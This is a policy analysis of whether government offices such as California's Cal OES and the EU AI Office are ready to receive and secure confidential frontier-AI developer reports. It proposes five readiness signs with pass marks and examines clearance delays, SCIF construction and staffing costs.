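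Designing and building the SCIF takes six months to a year or more, and the agency can't finish connecting the classified network until the room is built. If the connection takes another three months, nobody can read SCI there before October 2027. The average Top Secret clearance would arrive around July 27, so the SCIF would delay the office longer than vetting would, unless SCI nominations were very slow. The office could still receive company reports in July, because the unclassified system doesn't depend on the SCIF.

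Waiting for clearances costs far more than the investigations do. The early checks take longer for Top Secret posts, so the 14 people would start around March 25, not March 12. Each would then spend 124 days at work before they could open classified files. Those 1,736 days would cost $1.2 million to $1.7 million in pay and overhead. DCSA charges $471 more for a priority Top Secret investigation than for a standard one. A day of an analyst's time costs at least $700, so priority service would be worth buying if it saved two days, even allowing for useful unclassified work done during the wait. DCSA's price list doesn't show how much time priority service saves, so the agency should ask.

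The borrowed room looks like the best choice for a new office. It lets analysts see the ranking of developers at about the same cost and on the same date as the CUI version. If a few of them need SCI, they can use another agency's SCIF. The main risk is that the host may need its room back. The office can find out whether it needs its own SCIF by recording how often it uses borrowed ones. If its staff fill one every week for two quarters, or keep losing their bookings, it will have evidence to justify building one.

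None of these offices could safely accept a report on the day it received its funding. If developers had to file from the end of March 2027, two rounds of reports would be due by early July and four by the following January. Congress could avoid having reports fall due before an office is ready by setting the first deadline 30 days after the office's system receives its authorization to operate. An agency that disliked the task could then delay the authorization indefinitely, so the law would also need a latest date for the first reports. If the system still wasn't ready by that date, developers could keep their reports, file only the hashes, and let officials read the documents on the developers' premises.

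### Five signs that an office is ready

A developer can learn little from an office's opening date about whether its report will be kept safe or understood. Five signs of readiness are easier for an auditor or a legislative committee to check. The pass marks are judgements, and an office with more reports or fewer staff might need different ones.

| Sign | What to ask for | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
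| Cleared technical staff | Technical posts held by people with the required vetting, divided by all technical posts | Three quarters |
| Authorization to operate | The signature, its expiry date and the list of unfinished repairs | In force, with no serious repair overdue |
| Outside penetration test | The date, what the testers could attack, and proof that they rechecked the repairs | Within a year and since the last major change |
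| Time to expert reading | Days from arrival until a qualified analyst has written questions or recorded that there are none | Five working days for a quarterly report, one day for an incident |
| Rehearsed breach plan | The date, who took part, and how long it took to list the stolen files and call each company | Within a year, with every company called within a day |

Incident reports need the tighter limit because they may describe something still going on. California counts theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025). Developers there have 15 days to report one. Fist and colleagues note that the federal FRONTIER Act would allow only 72 hours. Even then, a company could report a Tuesday evening incident as late as Friday evening. An office without weekend cover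 would read the report on Monday morning, almost six days after the incident.

Publishing all five answers would help attackers, for example by revealing that nobody had tested the portal for 14 months. The staffing share and the reading time reveal less, so the office could publish those and give the rest to its auditor and a legislative committee.

### Passing on paper and failing in practice

An office can meet all these standards and still be unfit for the job. Suppose it has filled ten of its 16 technical posts, all with cleared people. It could report that 100% of its technical staff have clearances, although cleared staff fill only 63% of the posts. If only six of the ten have worked on a large training project, people who are both cleared and able to judge the reports fill just 38% of the posts. An agency under pressure to show progress will be tempted to hire generalists who are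 already cleared.

An authorization covers a particular system with a defined boundary, and analysts who summarise reports in email or keep a table of ratios on their laptops move secrets outside that boundary. A penetration test that lets testers attack the portal but forbids them to send staff a fake email will miss the route that hackers used against Arizona's courts. A breach rehearsal held on a weekday morning with all staff present shows little about how the office would respond on a Saturday when the administrator is on holiday. Staff may also be unable to open the response plan if it is stored on a server that the intruder has locked.

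The reading time is the easiest figure to misreport by accident, because software can record only that someone opened a file. An auditor can check it by asking a developer to file a dummy report containing an obvious mistake, such as shares of computing that add up to 112%. If nobody asks about the mistake within a week, nobody has read the report properly. The director should know about the exercise, so that the false figure can't affect a real decision, but the analysts shouldn't.

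California's new emergency-call network shows how wide the gap between connecting to a network and using it can be. The California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) reported that all of the state's roughly 450 dispatch centres were connected to the network, but only 23 had begun to move voice calls to it and none had finished. Cal OES, which runs the project, paused it in late 2024 after reports of lost and misrouted calls. It had originally expected to finish by 2022 at a five-year cost of $132 million. By March 2026 the state had spent $456.6 million and expected to finish in 2030.

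### California's Office of Emergency Services

Cal OES also receives the risk summaries that SB 53 requires. The governor's 2026–27 budget proposed two posts and $618,000 a year for Cal OES to run the confidential channel for those summaries and the channel for incident reports. The budget also proposed eight posts and $2.2 million for the state's Department of Justice to implement the same law.

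In March, committee staff recommended leaving the decision on both requests open, so these figures are what the governor requested, and the legislature may have approved something different. The legislature's cost estimate for SB 53 left out Cal OES because of late amendments to the bill.

Two people could handle the volume. If five developers filed every quarter, the office would have 20 summaries a year to read, besides incidents. But the Institute for Progress estimates that each technical post costs about $350,000, so two experts would cost about $700,000, and $618,000 wouldn't cover them even before any spending on the portal. If one resigned and the other fell ill, the state would have nobody assigned to read an incident report.

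They could ask colleagues at the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which owns the portal and which Cal OES runs with the highway patrol, the military department and the state's technology department. A 2022 budget request by Cal OES and its partners sought to expand the centre from 24 posts to 40, at $28.7 million a year. Its staff included network engineers, threat analysts and forensics experts. In 2021 it gave monthly threat briefings, some of them classified, so some of its staff must hold clearances and have a room for classified discussions. Their experience is useful for protecting reports, but hunting for hackers is different work from judging whether a model has sped up research.

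The centre's intelligence staff were already busy. They issued 111 advisories in the year to June 2024 and met every request, often by working beyond normal hours, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025). Cal OES estimated that threats from generative AI alone would require a 200% increase in their output. The governor has since announced a programme that should reduce some of the workload. Cal OES's director, Caroline Thomas Jacobs, expects it to help the agency "detect threats sooner", the California Governor's Office (2026) reported in August.

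Cal OES describes the submission channel better than any other part of its process. Developers and members of the public start from the same link on its page. This is convenient, but it means that anyone on the internet can send files to the system that also receives companies' summaries. Cal OES should at least keep the two kinds of submission on separate servers, and it may already do so.

Neither the page nor the budget proposal covers how the staff who read the summaries are vetted, where Cal OES stores the summaries, or whether outsiders have tested the portal. The centre's report to the legislature mentions a new server for digital evidence and a forensics lab, which might suit sensitive files, but the report covers a period before SB 53 existed. Judging by these documents, Cal OES has a working channel but probably too few readers. The documents don't show whether it meets the other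 signs of readiness.

Legislators have a reason to ask for an outside check instead of a written assurance, because the Senate committee's staff complained that earlier Cal OES updates on the emergency-call network had omitted or understated serious problems. Legislators can ask each year, when Cal OES sends them and the governor the annual report that SB 53 requires. The law, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, makes Cal OES leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report could still include an average reading time, which would compromise none of these.

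### The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that follow the code of practice send it their model reports. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code doesn't specify what developers should disclose about internal use. Two reports could therefore differ so much in detail that even a well-staffed office couldn't compare them.

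Companies mostly send these reports when they put a model on the European market, not every quarter. Even if the AI Office read each one within a day, it could still learn of an acceleration months after it began, so its test should also measure the time between the internal use and the report.

Commission staff need a security clearance to read EU information classified Confidential or higher, and their home countries' authorities vet them. A company's model report normally isn't classified, so an official can generally read one without a clearance, under the professional secrecy that binds all EU staff. The AI Office can therefore use technical experts more easily than a US office that works with Secret files, but it depends more on hiring checks and on limits to what each person can open. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but many of them work on funding, policy or law. To apply the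 first sign, an auditor would need to know how many work in technical safety posts and what vetting each of them had passed.

The Commission has directed companies to make submissions through EU SEND, its existing platform for exchanging confidential documents. This avoids the wait for a new portal, but it makes the AI Office dependent on a platform that other departments use and that it doesn't control. The date of the last outside test therefore matters as much as it would for a new portal.

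Under the AI Act, authorities may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it once they no longer need it. California's SB 53 has no such deletion requirement for the summaries. A separate 2023 EU regulation requires the EU's institutions to assess their cybersecurity regularly and report significant incidents to a central team.

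An office can have these duties and still carry them out poorly. The Act and the code don't oblige the AI Office to publish when its systems were last tested, how fast its experts read a report or whether it has rehearsed its response to a breach. The European Parliament could ask for this information in confidence, and a legislative committee in Sacramento could ask the same of California's office.

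Developers can also partly test whether the office is ready. A company could put a technical question in the middle of its next report, such as whether the office wants internal computing measured in chip-hours or tokens, and record how many days the office takes to answer.
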